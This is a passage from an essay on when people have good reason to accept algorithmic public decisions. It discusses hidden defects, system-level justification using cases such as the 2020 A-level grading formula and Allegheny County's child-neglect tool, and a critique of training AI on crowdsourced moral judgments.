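People can also reject a decision that deserves acceptance. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes two good reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. The decider may be more likely to be right, as a surgeon usually is about surgery, or the procedure may be a fair way to settle a disagreement, as an election is. A resident who rejects an honest count of the parking vote does so despite having good reason to accept it.

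The first reply to the argument is that stable compliance is valuable whatever produces it. A town can't maintain roads if everyone who lost a vote refuses to pay, and residents can't personally check every count. A procedure that nobody accepts also won't settle anything, however fair it is. These are good reasons to care about acceptance, but they don't justify producing it with empty letters, because people who discover the trick may distrust the honest letters too.

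The second reply is that people notice some defects. Swedish pupils were less accepting when the organisers made them repeat a vote, and people followed a rule less often after a corrupt election. More than nine in ten British consumers noticed when a lender had used false data about an applicant. But in each case the defect was visible or the researchers had pointed it out, whereas nobody worked out that the model predicting bar exam results considered only race and gender.

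How much acceptance shows about a procedure therefore depends on the kind of defect. Suppose half of all procedures are sound and losers accept a sound one 80% of the time. They accept an openly rigged one only 30% of the time, but one with a hidden defect 75% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the unsound procedures are all openly rigged, the chance that an accepted procedure is sound is:

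0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 73%

If the defects are all hidden, it is:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 52%

That is hardly better than the 50% we had before anyone asked the losers. With these numbers, a sudden fall in acceptance is a good reason to investigate, but high acceptance does not justify skipping an audit.

### Justifying the whole system

The letters in the German study, the GDPR and Article 86 all concern explanations of single decisions. Pamuk argues that citizens need something else, because they also have to judge whether a public authority should be using the system at all. An authority can justify five things:

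1. why a person got the result she did
2. why the decision rule is acceptable
3. why the system pursues the particular goal it does
4. how its designers trained it to reach that goal, and how well it does so
5. how it distributes benefits and burdens across society

Counterfactual reasons and technical transparency mostly cover the first two. A *system-level justification* covers the other three, and the responsible officials give it in terms the public can understand and argue about. For the parking discount, the town would explain why it uses last year's income, how many eligible people it wrongly refuses, whether freelancers lose more often than employees, and why it thinks this is fair. The resident could then join with other refused freelancers to challenge the rule. From an explanation of her own case, she would learn only that she could qualify by earning less or filing different papers.

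Pamuk also argues that although counterfactuals give people more power to get what they want, they can give the state more power over them. If a child protection system told parents that they could keep their child by moving house, they would have little choice but to move, even if they couldn't see why it mattered. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoke their visas. Students given a counterfactual would learn which phrases to avoid and could protect themselves by censoring what they write, but the public still wouldn't know how the government defined support for terrorism or whether the system treated different nationalities alike.

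Technical transparency creates a different dependence, on the experts who can interpret the details. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about a tool that helps staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. It published information about its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and an evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the predictions. The affected families can't settle this dispute, and Pamuk finds that county officials never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to these families.

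Pamuk's best example is the British government's 2020 attempt to calculate A-level grades, which decide university places, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The formula used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could then trace the unequal results to a choice someone had made. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk notes that the formula broke no law, so courts applying the existing rules might have found nothing wrong.

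These explanations failed badly to win acceptance. On Pamuk's view they still worked, because they helped the public reject a bad system and hold the people responsible to account. But the students had also just lost grades, and in most of the experiments losing matters more than procedure. They might have protested without any explanation, so the case doesn't prove that the justification caused the outcry, and its main effect may have been to show people whom to blame.

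A system-level justification can't replace an individual one. The resident may agree that the discount system is fair overall and still need to know that the software mixed up her income with her neighbour's. Officials can also describe a whole system selectively, as NICE did when it left out most of its special limits. Pamuk concedes that justification gives citizens power only where they pay attention and can sanction officials.

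### Asking a crowd what is fair

A town might try to avoid the argument over values by showing thousands of residents invented applications, asking who deserves the discount, and training an AI system on their answers. Designers of such systems hope that this will give the results some of the authority of a democratic decision. Schuster and Kilov argue that it doesn't, because it provides neither of the two good reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with.

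The first reason would be that the crowd is probably right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. If each of 101 people is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each is right only 40% of the time. With photographs, researchers can find out whether people are usually right by checking who is in the picture. Disputed moral questions have no such check, and a whole society may share a prejudice, for example against older people.

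The second reason would be that the procedure was fair. Schuster and Kilov compare two ways to decide whether past drug or alcohol abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate a proposal, know what they are voting for and see how the votes add up. People who label thousands of invented cases don't know what rule the system will learn from them or how their answers will affect it. Someone who loses under that rule can't even say who adopted it or when. Schuster and Kilov extend the objection to language models trained on people's ratings of the models' answers, since the raters don't know what the model will learn either.

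This argument concerns whether people would have good reason to accept such a system, but they might accept it even without good reason. If a transparency cue can raise acceptance, the statement "thousands of residents helped to design this" may well do so too, and that acceptance could be unearned.

The objection is convincing against using crowdsourced judgments in place of a vote. It is weaker if the town uses them to draft a rule, publishes the rule with examples of who would gain and lose, and then lets residents debate it and vote. That works if the system's behaviour can be summarised in a form residents can read. If it depends on thousands of interacting factors, residents can at most vote on a set of test results, and they have to trust whoever chose the tests.
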